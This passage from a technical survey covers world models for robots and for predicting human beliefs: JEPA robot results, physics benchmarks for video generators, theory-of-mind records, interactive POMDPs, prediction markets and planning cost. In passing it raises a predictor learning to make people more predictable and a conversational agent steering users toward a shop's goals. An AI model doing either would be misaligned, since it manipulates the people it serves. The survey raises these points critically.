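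NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) is closer to what a robot needs. It handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one model. It represents an action as the movement of a camera, hand or gripper from one moment to the next, and the position of the fingers or gripper. This common format lets the model learn from cars, robots and people wearing head cameras. Researchers can therefore collect action data without a robot, as long as they track the person's movements. Cosmos 3 generates the video that should follow from a sequence of actions. It can also generate the actions and video together when given a task, which makes it a policy as well as a world model.

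### Success rates on robots

The newest results for robot arms come mainly from JEPA models. Each system in the table receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result resembles it.

| System | Test | Recordings with actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA (8B) | Real Franka arm: grasp, lift, pick and place | 6,692 hours | 67%, 50%, 27% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Real B601-RS arm: six tasks | Under 62 hours, plus 180 demonstrations and 360 practice episodes | 20% |
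| RS-JEPA | The same six tasks | The same | 53% |
| Slot-JEPA | Simulated arm: four kinds of task | DROID recordings | 86% |

RoboJEPA was not trained for these tasks. For comparison, Zholus and colleagues tested π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions directly into actions. It succeeded at 53% of pick-and-place attempts, twice RoboJEPA's rate, but at only 5% of grasps and none of the lifts. Placing an object requires lifting it first, so the policy could clearly make the movement. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data. A goal image avoids this problem, but it can't express an instruction such as "don't wake anyone".

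The six-task test comes from *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026). Both systems started from the same world model, but RS-JEPA adds a self-model that learns from practice which intermediate goals the robot can reach. When a cup blocked a drawer, V-JEPA 2-AC opened the drawer in 3 of 20 trials, while RS-JEPA moved the cup first and succeeded in 12. Across all 120 trials, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24, while RS-JEPA succeeded in 26 before practice and 64 after it. A model of how objects move was therefore not enough for these tasks without a model of the robot's own limits.

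*Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a scene as a set of objects instead of the grid of image patches used in earlier versions. It scored 86%, compared with 35% for V-JEPA 2.1 on the same tasks. A better predictor using the old patches reached 58%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on objects.

High scores in simulation can fall sharply when the scenes vary. *La-JEPA* (2026) trained a robot policy with a similar kind of prediction. On 20 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 95% of the time in clean scenes but only 57% of the time in randomised ones. Training it on 50 tasks instead of 20 lowered the success rate in randomised scenes to 50%.

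Cosmos 3 did well as a policy. A version trained further on DROID scored 39.7 in NVIDIA's robot evaluation, against 28.1 for π0.5, and ranked first on RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies. This shows that learning to generate video helps a robot act, but a policy can choose good actions even if the video it generates with them is wrong, so the video's accuracy needs to be tested separately.

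### Physical laws or familiar scenes

A model that had learned the laws of motion, rather than how to imitate familiar scenes, could predict a collision at a speed it had never seen. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested video generators for this ability, using simple synthetic videos of moving and colliding shapes. The generators predicted well when speeds and sizes were within the range of the training data but failed outside it. Larger models and more data did not remove the failure. The generators often produced motion that resembled the nearest training example, and they matched examples by colour more readily than by speed.

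Physics-IQ, a benchmark from the following year, uses videos of real objects. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), the benchmark's creators used three camera angles to film 66 experiments, including ones on collisions, flowing liquids, reflections, heat and magnetism. A generator sees the start of an experiment and has to produce the next five seconds of video. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. The creators filmed every experiment twice, and a generator scores 100 if its video is as close to the first take as the second take is. In the original tests, all the generators showed a very limited grasp of physics, and how realistic their videos looked was largely unrelated to their physical accuracy.

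Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found flaws in the benchmark. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or incorrect instructions and 59 contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. They corrected both and tested six models:

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 29.1 |
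| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

A low score can have causes other than bad physics. Given the original instructions for a motionless rubber duck on a table, Wan 2.2 added a hand that reached in and touched the duck, which is a wrong prediction but breaks no physical law. The benchmark also penalises a generator for a plausible outcome that differs from the filmed one. With the original instructions, Sora 2's score fell from 40.6 in October 2025 to 15.7 in April 2026, although no new version had been announced.

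Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid comparing a generated video with one correct recording. They show two objects in the same scene and check a relation that must hold between them. For example, if two blocks of different mass slide down identical slopes with equal friction, they must arrive together, whatever the camera angle or playback speed. If the relation requires two measured quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ to be equal, the score is

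$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

Two blocks that arrive after 2 and 3 seconds score 0.8. If one takes almost four times as long as the other, they score 0.42. The best of the six generators tested also averaged 0.42 overall, and the worst averaged 0.15, although all six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality.

The generators' scores varied between tests. Google's Omni, for example, scored 0.85 on the sliding blocks but 0.05 on collisions in which a ball pushes a block. Two of the eight tests check only which object travels further, and every model did so badly on them that they pull down the averages. Without those two, the best average would be 0.52. In both model families where Thozhiyoor and colleagues could compare sizes, larger models scored higher overall but lower on at least one test.

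These results do not cover Genie 4, which came out a month later. They also may not apply to Dreamer or JEPA models, which do not have to produce convincing footage. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 consistently suggests that video generators have learned many regularities of motion, but not laws that hold reliably from one scene to the next.

### Why realistic video can be wrong

Tests of visual quality measure whether images are sharp, movement is smooth and objects keep their appearance. A video of one block sliding down a slope can pass these tests at almost any speed, because the viewer does not know the block's mass or the roughness of the slope. An error in the speed becomes visible only when a second block arrives at the wrong time.

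Some causes of motion are not visible in an image. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact with other objects uncertain. A full metal jug and an empty one look the same from the side. If a robot lifts the jug too fast, a video generator can show it rising smoothly or slipping, and both videos may look real. To know which will happen, the robot might need to push the jug gently or use a sense of touch.

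Video generators are also better at showing the right objects than at making them behave correctly. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each requested video into questions about its objects, actions and physics. Veo 3 scored 0.98 on objects and 0.68 on physics, and Sora 2 scored 0.95 and 0.69. Although the objects contribute most to a viewer's first impression, a robot's success can depend on a physical detail, such as whether its gripper touches a glass in a few frames.

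### Correcting physics with a reward model

One response to these errors is to train video generators the way developers train chatbots. *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that generators learn physics poorly because their training videos show only successful actions. It adds a reward model that scores generated robot videos, so that training can discourage bad ones.

GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, rated robot videos from 1 to 6 on four qualities: physical realism, natural robot movement, task completion and visual quality. Peng and colleagues used the ratings to form about 235,000 pairs of videos. They looked for pairs that differed clearly on one quality and little on the others, so that a preference for better physics would not simply reflect sharper images. They then trained a reward model on these pairs to give a separate score for each quality,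 using the Bradley-Terry formula that developers also use for chatbots.

They then trained a version of Cosmos with 2 billion parameters to raise a weighted sum of the scores. The training algorithm, PPO, needs to know how much more or less likely each update makes a given video, which is impractical to compute for this kind of generator. Peng and colleagues estimate it from the generator's loss when it removes noise from that video:

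$$\text{ratio} \approx \exp(L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}).$$

If an update lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4, the algorithm treats the video as about 11% more likely than before.

| Quality (1 to 10) | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Natural robot movement | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Completion of the task | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Visual quality | 7.2 | 7.3 |

GPT-4o also gave these scores, so, as with RLHF, the test can miss the same errors as the training signal. Peng and colleagues did check the reward model against five human experts, who rated 300 videos. It matched their preferences 85% of the time overall but only 79% on physics, the lowest of the four. After training, two measures of how closely the generated frames match real ones became slightly worse, while three broader measures of similarity improved. None of the main experiments tests whether a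 robot acts better with the corrected model.

A further problem is that Peng and colleagues based the preferences on videos from RH20T, a collection of real robot recordings, which cannot violate the laws of physics. GPT-4o's ratings of physical realism must therefore reflect how natural the motion looked, or mistakes in judging it. Thozhiyoor and colleagues' results give little reason to trust such judgements. They asked four other vision-language models whether videos obeyed a stated physical relation. The best was right about two-thirds of the time, and the other three were right 50% to 55% of the time, close to guessing.

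ReWorld therefore reintroduces the reward model, and the difficulty of judging what it scores, into a method meant to replace guesses about consequences with predictions. However, the reward here depends on whether a prediction is accurate, not whether an outcome is good, so developers can replace the judge with measurements. A program could reward a generator when two blocks arrive together, much as it rewards a chatbot for code that passes its tests. Principia covers only eight simple kinds of motion, with no liquids or soft objects, so checking predictions about most of what happens in a kitchen would still require real recordings or a fallible judge.

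## Predicting what people will believe and do

A social world model has to predict what people believe, because people act on their beliefs. These can't be measured directly. A program can measure when two blocks reach the bottom of a slope, but no instrument records where someone believes their tea is. *MindWorldBench* (2026), a test for video generators, describes a typical mistake called omniscient bias, in which a character acts as if they knew everything about the scene when they should act on an outdated belief. For example, if a robot moved a walking frame while its owner slept, a model with this bias would show the owner waking and walking straight to the frame's new location.

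### Why people are harder to predict than objects

Most of what determines a person's next action is hidden. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) compares models of the physical world with models of people's minds. A physical model includes states such as position, size and material, and actions that move things. A model of people adds beliefs, intentions and emotions to the state. It must also represent mental actions, such as recalling a memory, and people's awareness of their own thoughts.

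Social norms also affect behaviour and, unlike physical laws, they vary. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* gives the example of a promise, whose effect on trust depends on the culture, the history between the two people and how sincere the promise seems. A robot that learned from homes where guests take off their shoes will wrongly expect the same in homes where guests keep them on, even if the floors are identical.

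Unlike physical objects, people also form expectations about the agent and adjust their behaviour to it. If they learn what the agent has predicted, the prediction can change what happens. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020.

Suppose a pharmacy's app forecasts how many customers will come at noon. Without a forecast, 100 would come, but for every two customers in the forecast, one person decides to come later. If the forecast is $f$, then $100 - 0.5f$ people come. When the app forecasts 100, only 50 come. If the developers retrain the model on that result and it forecasts 50, then 75 come. Further rounds of retraining produce 62.5, then 68.75, approaching 66.7, the only forecast that is still correct after the app publishes it. Now suppose people react more strongly, so that $100 - 1.2f$ come, or nobody if that is negative. Retraining then alternates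 between forecasts of 100 and 0 forever, although a forecast of about 45 would be correct.

Other forecasts make themselves come true. If a model predicts that a resident of a care home will refuse a walk, the staff may stop offering one, and the records will then appear to confirm the prediction. A predictor rewarded for accuracy could even learn to produce forecasts that make people more predictable. Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training to remove this incentive, but a forecast made without it can still change behaviour. An agent that doesn't share its forecasts avoids the direct effect, though its actions may reveal what it expects.

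### Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

A planner starts with beliefs and a goal and works out an action. *Inverse planning* runs this in the other direction: it starts with an action and works out which beliefs and goals would explain it. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it in 2009 as an account of how people understand each other. If someone with belief $b$ and goal $g$ takes action $a$, Bayes' rule gives

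$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b, g), \qquad P(a \mid b, g) \propto e^{\lambda Q_{b,g}(a)}.$$

Here $Q_{b,g}(a)$ is how good the action looks to a person with that belief and goal, and $\lambda$ is how reliably they choose the action that looks best.

Suppose a carer moved a resident's tea from the cupboard to the drawer. The resident's pills are on the shelf, as always. A robot estimates a 60% chance that the resident wants tea and a 40% chance that they want the pills. Independently of that, it estimates a 50% chance that they noticed the move. The resident then opens the cupboard.

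Suppose opening the place where the resident expects to find what they want is worth 1, opening either of the others is worth 0, and $\lambda = 3$. A resident who wants tea and doesn't know it was moved opens the cupboard 91% of the time. One who wants the pills, or who knows where the tea is, opens it 5% of the time. Seeing the resident open the cupboard therefore raises the probability that they want tea and have an outdated belief from 30% to 90%, and the robot can helpfully tell them that the tea is in the drawer.

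The conclusion depends on how rational the robot assumes the resident to be. With $\lambda = 1$, which describes someone who often opens the wrong door, the probability rises only to 54%. The conclusion also depends on which goals the robot considers. If there is a 10% chance that the resident wants a biscuit, and biscuits are in the cupboard, the probability falls from 90% to 67%. If the robot's list of goals leaves out biscuits, more calculation will not correct its estimate.

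Inverse planning also requires the robot to solve a planning problem for every combination of belief and goal. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists AutoToM, which automates inverse planning, among several methods that provide structure for reasoning but do not scale well.

### Beliefs about the agent

The resident may also be reasoning about the robot. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the *interactive POMDP* in 2005 to represent this. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent assigns probabilities to states of the world. In an interactive one, agent $i$ assigns probabilities to pairs $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is a state of the world and $m_j$ is a possible model of the other person, including their goals and beliefs. To predict what happens after its own action $a_i$, the agent averages over what the other person might do:

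$$P(s' \mid s, m_j, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j).$$

The beliefs inside $m_j$ can include beliefs about agent $i$, which can include beliefs about $j$, and so on. The theory limits this nesting to a fixed depth so that it doesn't continue forever. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent models others as level-0 agents, a level-2 agent models them as level-1 agents, and so on.

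The extra levels can change what a piece of evidence means. Suppose a resident takes a daily pill 80% of the time. When they skip it, they throw it away 5% of the time and otherwise leave it in its box. If the robot finds the box empty, there is a 1.2% chance that the resident skipped the pill. The resident then discovers that the robot reports skipped pills to a relative, and starts throwing away half of the pills they skip. An empty box now means an 11% chance of a skipped pill. The resident is reasoning at level 1, so the robot needs to reason at level 2 to notice the change. At level 1, it would still estimate 1.2%, even though its reports had made an empty box weaker evidence that the resident took the pill.

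Each level of nested belief multiplies the computation. If the robot has six possible models of the resident, each containing six models of the robot, and each of those containing six models of the resident, it must track 216 chains of belief. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, so recent systems do most of this reasoning with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people think of each other.

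### A written record of who knows what

Instead of solving planning problems, Zhou and colleagues use a language model to turn a story into a structured record. For each step, the record lists the state of the world, what each person observes and what each person does. It stores beliefs, goals and emotions with that person's observations, marked as private. For the tea, it might look like this:

| Step | State | The resident's observations | The carer's observations | Action |
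|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea in the cupboard | Sees the tea in the cupboard | Sees the tea in the cupboard | The resident leaves the kitchen |
| 2 | Tea in the cupboard | Sees nothing in the kitchen | Sees that the resident has left | The carer moves the tea to the drawer |
| 3 | Tea in the drawer | Sees closed doors, believes the tea is in the cupboard | Sees the resident return | The resident opens the cupboard |

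Ordinary stories leave much of this out because writers rarely state what each character failed to see. People can also use the record to check an inference before anyone relies on it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the record on five sets of questions about what characters know and want. Seven language models answered each set using step-by-step reasoning, once from the story alone and once with a record written by OpenAI's o3 added. Adding the record improved results in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and question set.

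| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | Average score, story only | Average score, with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where a character thinks an object is | 87.3% | 92.5% |
| ParaToMi | The same, in more varied language | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| HiToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| FANToM | Who knows what in a conversation that people join and leave | 38.5% | 49.6% |
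| MMToM-QA | What someone searching a home wants and believes | 57.0% | 59.8% |

The FANToM scores are low because a model has to answer every question about a passage correctly to get credit for it. On that test, o1, an older OpenAI model, improved the most, from 41.5% to 62.3%. Three of the five combinations that got worse were on HiToM, which also had the smallest average gain. The record therefore helped least with nested beliefs, the kind that interactive POMDPs were designed for.

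Writing the record seems to be useful in itself, not just because o3 does the hard part for weaker models. A record written by the smaller o3-mini raised o1's score on ParaToMi from 83.5% to 94.3%. Some of the gain may still come from the instructions given to the model that wrote the records, which explained each benchmark's assumptions, for example that ToMi characters see everything in the room they are in.

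Knowing who knows what also matters for privacy. In a test that required models to summarise a meeting without revealing secrets to outsiders, the record raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 74%. But it improved the rates of only four of the seven models, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 83.5% to 78.5%.

### Looking ahead in a conversation

Zhou and colleagues propose *Foresee and Act* for choosing what to say next, which is harder than answering questions about a finished story. An agent drafts an action, a second language model predicts the next social state, including how the other person will interpret the action, and the agent revises its draft using the prediction. The method predicts only one future, one step ahead, unlike Pham and colleagues' model, which predicts several responses with probabilities.

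Foresee and Act was tested on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of difficult role-playing scenarios in which two characters have private goals. Each agent had 100 conversations with GPT-4o and was scored from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal. The method improved most pairings of agent and predictor, by up to 18%, but made some worse. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, did worse with predictions from o1, perhaps because it could not make good use of them.

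The model that was better at conversation was not better at prediction. As agents without help, GPT-4.1 scored 6.01 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.52. As predictors for other agents, they were almost equal, at 6.34 and 6.36. A developer might therefore want different models for the two jobs.

Zhou and colleagues also compared cooperative scenarios, such as two people trying to find out which friends they have in common, with competitive ones, such as haggling over the price of a television. Predictions helped in both, but they helped more in the competitive ones. This makes sense because people who share a goal can tell each other what they know, while a buyer has to guess the seller's lowest price.

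The method helped most when the agent was working against the other party. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), one benefit of modelling minds is that an agent can plan its conversation strategically and guide users towards their goals. The same predictions would help a shop's chatbot guide users towards the shop's goals. SOTOPIA's goal score can't distinguish these uses, since it measures whether the agent achieved its own goal. The agent's partner was GPT-4o, so a higher score doesn't show that the agent would anticipate a person.

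### Physical and mental changes together

The record keeps the state of the world and people's beliefs side by side, but leaves a language model to work out informally how each affects the other. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, write this interaction into the transition function. They divide the state into a physical part and a mental part, and they divide each action in the same way. If Alice has hidden a gift in the closet and tells Bob to look in the kitchen, the physical action is speaking and pointing, and the mental action is misleading Bob. The transition is

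$$T(s' \mid s, a) = T_{\text{phy}}\left(s'_{\text{phy}} \mid s_{\text{phy}}, s_{\text{ment}}, a_{\text{phy}}\right) \cdot T_{\text{ment}}\left(s'_{\text{ment}} \mid s_{\text{phy}}, s_{\text{ment}}, a_{\text{phy}}, a_{\text{ment}}\right).$$

The physical prediction uses the mental state because Bob's search for the gift determines where he walks. It does not use the mental action because Alice's intention has no physical effect until she speaks or points. The mental prediction uses all the inputs because Alice can use the same words to reassure, joke or deceive.

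One weakness of the equation is that both predictions start from the present state and neither uses the other's result. Suppose a robot carrying a tray has a 20% chance of dropping it, and the drop would startle a person nearby. The physical part predicts a 20% chance of a drop and the mental part predicts a 20% chance that the person is startled, but the product treats the two events as independent. It therefore wrongly gives a 16% chance that the tray falls and the person stays calm, and a 16% chance that the tray doesn't fall but the person is startled anyway. The model could correct the error at the next step, or avoid it by making the mental prediction depend on the new physical state.

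Fei and Zhao implement the idea in MENTIS, which uses existing language models without further training. It has five stages:

1. It converts a story, a set of images or a video into a physical and mental state.
2. It works out what the person in question can see, hear and infer, leaving out what they have no way of knowing.
3. It divides each possible action into its physical and mental parts.
4. It predicts the physical and mental state that would follow each action.
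5. It scores each predicted future for consistency with the person's mind, physical plausibility and social appropriateness.

A fixed rule then picks the action with the highest score. The team built a test of 448 scenes, each with six possible actions, and asked which one a particular character was most likely to take. The team ran eight language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the test with different parts of the system in place.

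| System | Average F1 score over eight models |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Majority vote of six step-by-step answers | 77.9 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental state | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical state | 71.4 |
| MENTIS with the two transitions predicted independently | 81.5 |
| People | 98.5 |

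Removing the mental state lowered every model's score by between 10.5 and 16.3 points, to barely above the score for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Removing the physical state lowered scores even more. This fits the tea example, where a belief about the cupboard is no use for prediction unless the model also includes the cupboard's location.

Fei and Zhao tested one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, by replacing the output of individual stages with correct answers written by people. Correct predictions of the next state helped most, adding 3.5 points, while correct descriptions of the current state added 2.8. Predicting how people's thinking would change was therefore a bigger obstacle than understanding what they think now. The same model gained 26.4 points over direct answers in scenes about relationships between people, and 14 points in scenes about objects.

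Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting human decisions requires modelling minds. Their results support a narrower claim, because they wrote the scenes and chose the correct answers themselves, and nobody observed what people did in those situations. Whether social forecasts match real behaviour is a question about grounding. People's near-perfect score also suggests that the scenes were unusually clear. People with the same beliefs and goals often act differently from one another, and a test with one right answer can't show whether a model gives a sensible probability to each possible action.

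The scoring stage also brings judgements about what people should do back into predictions of what they will do. MENTIS lowers the scores of socially inappropriate actions and gives zero to any it classifies as unsafe or illegal. But people do take such actions, including theft, and a household robot especially needs to foresee them.

People's reactions also depend on their past, which a short scene cannot contain. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a model that keeps a running record of one person's experiences and how that person interpreted them, to follow their state of mind over time.

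### Beliefs in prediction markets

Forecasts about large groups are easier to check if the group leaves a public record. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people bet on future events. A contract might pay $1 if the Bank of Japan raises interest rates in December and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 69 cents, Yu and colleagues treat this price as a collective belief that a rise is 69% likely.

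The state in their model is a question and its prices over the last 16 days, and the action is a news story. Learning how news moves beliefs requires knowing which story caused each price change, but nobody has recorded this. Yu and colleagues therefore give a large language model the day's stories and the price that followed, and have it estimate in hindsight how likely each story is to explain the change. When the Bank of Japan contract rose from 69 to 84 cents, for example, the language model assigned a 95% probability to an article saying that the bank would consider a rate increase.

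Two smaller models then learn from these labels. One predicts, without seeing the later price, which story will matter. The other predicts how far a given story will move the price. The forecast combines them:

$$\hat{v}_{t+1} = v_t + \sum_i P(i)\, \mu(s_t, e_i),$$

where $v_t$ is today's price, $P(i)$ is the probability that story $e_i$ is the one that matters, and $\mu$ is the change it would cause. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents. One story has a 60% chance of mattering and would add 15 cents, another has a 10% chance and would subtract 2, and there is a 30% chance that no story matters. The forecast is 48.8 cents.

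The data cover about 12,800 daily price changes in more than 3,200 markets, and the test used only prices from November 2025 onwards. On Kalshi, the model predicted the direction of the change correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative. On Polymarket, it was correct 53.5% of the time, while a program that used only past prices and no news reached 59.2%.

The model did much better where the hindsight model had found a relevant story, scoring 84.5% on Kalshi and 68.5% on Polymarket. However, the hindsight model picked these cases after seeing the new price, so a forecaster couldn't know in advance which days they were. It found a relevant story in only 19% of cases on Kalshi and 10% on Polymarket.

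These predictions still have real answers, unlike the social effects that Sun and colleagues projected from chatbots' advice. But it is not obvious what the prices measure. Yu and colleagues argue that prices approximate traders' average belief, because traders risk their own money and so think carefully. They consider surveys and social media less reliable because the people who respond or post are not representative.

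Traders are not representative either, and those with more money have more influence. If every trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. For example, if 100 traders with $10 each think an event is 40% likely and one trader with $9,000 thinks it is 70% likely, the price will be 67 cents.

Some price changes may not reflect beliefs about the event. On Polymarket, 42% of large changes later reversed, compared with 17% on Kalshi. Yu and colleagues suspect that Polymarket has more automated trading, in which programs respond to the market itself. Even a perfect price would measure only what traders expect. The price of the Bank of Japan contract gives little information about whether people in Japan want higher interest rates or how they would cope with them, which an agent that advises borrowers would need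 to know.

Yu and colleagues also use the model to simulate hypothetical events. It predicted that a 30% fall in oil prices would lower the price of the Bank of Japan contract by 16 cents, which is plausible because cheaper oil reduces inflation. It also predicted that record corporate profits from a weak yen would lower the contract's price by 13 cents. The researchers consider this second prediction a mistake, because a weak yen makes imports more expensive and puts pressure on the bank to raise rates.

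Such simulations are interventional predictions only if the news is independent of whatever else is moving the price. That assumption is reasonable for a scheduled announcement but not for an article about the market's own behaviour. The hindsight labels can also be wrong. For several contracts on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the hindsight model attributed changes in different directions to the same article, although the article only reported that the price was flat.

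Publishing the forecasts would also influence the prices they predict. If traders trusted the model and it predicted a fall of 16 cents, they would sell, and the price could fall by that much even if the event was as likely as before. The model would then look accurate because people had followed it. Yu and colleagues warn that public forecasts could distort the consensus they are meant to measure, and that someone could use the model to find news that would shift public opinion in a chosen direction.

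### One model or several

Yu and colleagues' model contains no physical objects, while the robot models in the previous section contain no beliefs. In their October 2025 position paper on unifying the two kinds of model, Zhang and colleagues argue that neither can predict everyday life alone. Traffic depends on drivers' stress and respect for rules as well as on how vehicles move. In a care home, an anxious resident is more likely to drop things, and a cluttered room or a robot's sudden movement can make the resident more anxious.

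One paper proposes a single model whose state includes the environment, each person's body, each person's mind and the relationship between every pair of people. Its transition function would predict all of these together, so it could represent loops in which anxiety leads to an accident, which leads to more anxiety. The paper contains no experiments.

Feedback of this kind does not always require a model of minds. If sudden movements by a robot often come before dropped cups, a purely physical model can learn to predict the drops without any variable for anxiety. But the model will miss the danger when the resident is anxious about bad news they mentioned yesterday, because nothing in the last few seconds of video shows that anxiety. As Fei and Zhao point out, modelling minds is worthwhile when the physical scene does not reveal the mental state and the mental state changes which action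 is best. Deciding whether to hand someone a cup often meets this condition, but closing a gripper around the cup does not.

The main practical reason to keep the models separate is that there is much less data about people's beliefs than about objects. Robots can learn about objects from thousands of hours of recordings, as RoboJEPA did, but these recordings do not include what anyone nearby believed. Fei and Zhao's test includes beliefs for 448 scenes, of which only 28 are videos, and people had to write them by hand. The training data for a single model would contain vastly more physics than psychology. With separate models, each can use the data available for its subject, and the model of people can learn from novels and conversations that have no useful physical detail.

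Evaluation is also harder for a joint model. A camera can show where a cup landed, but researchers have to ask people whether they were anxious, or infer it. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing sensory predictions first, then physical and social predictions separately, and finally questions that combine them, such as how a crowd's movement would change if its anxiety rose. The combined questions matter most for their proposal, but their answers are hard to check because nobody can film the same crowd both calm and anxious. When a joint model gets such a question wrong, it may also be difficult to tell whether the error came from its social or physical predictions.

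Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow as they pass back and forth between the physical and social parts. If an error grows by 20% at each step, it will be about 38 times as large after 20 steps. Using separate models doesn't remove this problem if they exchange predictions, but developers can inspect what passes between them.

The results from MENTIS suggest a compromise in which separate modules predict physical and mental changes from a shared state. Predicting the two independently lowered the score by 6.4 points, so each prediction benefits from information about the other part of the state. But even the full version of MENTIS uses separate modules, which read the same description of the scene, so the results are not evidence for training one network to predict everything. Separate modules would also let a household keep the part that stores people's beliefs and feelings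 under stricter control than the part that stores furniture locations.

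## Approximate planning with a learned model

A robot that can predict how objects move and how people react still has to choose what to do, and there are far too many possible futures to compare them all. Practical planners evaluate only a tiny fraction of these futures and differ mainly in which ones they leave out.

### The cost of considering every future

Suppose a household robot has 10 possible actions at each step, and its world model samples 5 outcomes of each action. Looking one step ahead takes 50 predictions. Each predicted state then needs another 50, so the sixth step alone takes $50^6$, or about 15.6 billion. A language model that describes each new state in words might need 2 seconds per prediction. If it makes the predictions one after another, the sixth step alone will take about 990 years, all before the robot chooses its first action.

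| Method | Predictions | Time at 2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Consider 10 actions with 5 outcomes each, 6 steps ahead | 15.6 billion | 990 years |
| Improve 300 sequences of 6 actions over 10 rounds | 18,000 | 10 hours |
| Compare 3 candidates, 2 steps ahead | 6 | 12 seconds |

Running the 300 sequences in parallel would cut the 10 hours to 2 minutes, although the amount of computation would stay the same. Faster hardware would help much less with the full calculation in the first row, which would still take about six months at a thousandth of a second per prediction. Adding a seventh step would increase that to 25 years.

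In a small world, an agent can avoid most of this work. Different sequences of actions often lead to the same state, so it can calculate each state's value once and reuse it, a method known as dynamic programming. The robot waiter had only four states, but a kitchen with 20 objects that could each be in any of 10 places has $10^{20}$ arrangements, not counting what anyone believes about them.

### Hidden states and other people's plans

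Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that if an agent sees the whole state, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the number of states. They also showed that if part of the state is hidden, finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems.

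Planning is difficult because a plan must cover every series of observations the agent might make. Suppose the robot has two actions, and after each one its camera either detects a shine on the floor or doesn't. A three-step plan has seven decision points (one at the first step, two at the second and four at the third), so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible plans. A six-step plan has 63 decision points, which allow about nine billion billion plans. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches its goal with a given probability.

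These results describe the worst case. Many practical problems are easier because most observations make no difference to the best action.

Planning takes even more computation when other people are planning too. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that finding the best joint plan for even two agents that share a goal but see different things is *NEXP-complete*, which means that provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The computation also grows rapidly for a robot that plans alone but simulates the people around it. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) treats another person as a planner with their own world model, so simulating that person's planning takes further predictions.

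The planner in the table that needs the least computation makes 6 predictions. If the robot must simulate, for each prediction, a person who also compares three options two steps ahead, the total rises to 42 predictions and 84 seconds. If the simulated person works out the robot's plans in the same way, the total rises to 258 predictions and more than 8 minutes.

The usual shortcut is to have a model predict the person's response directly, as Foresee and Act does. This takes much less computation, but the prediction may stay the same when the person has a new reason to behave differently, as the resident did after discovering that the robot was reporting skipped pills.

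### Sampling outcomes and action sequences

The 990-year calculation is already approximate, because the world model samples 5 outcomes of each action instead of listing them all. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng analysed this method, *sparse sampling*, in 1999. The planner samples a few outcomes of each action and estimates the value of each outcome by repeating the procedure from that outcome. It then averages the estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

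Kearns and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal choice does not depend on the number of states. Planning in a kitchen with $10^{20}$ arrangements therefore takes no more samples than planning in a world with four states, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of steps. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee for an AI that runs a government required more than 640,000 futures per action and at least 64 steps. Even if the AI had only two actions, the last step of a full tree would take around $10^{391}$ predictions.

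Sparse sampling tends to miss rare outcomes. Silently moving the walking frame caused a fall 2.4% of the time, so five samples would contain no fall in 89% of cases. The planner would need 124 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one fall. A world model that outputs the probability of a fall avoids this problem, because the planner can use the 2.4% directly.

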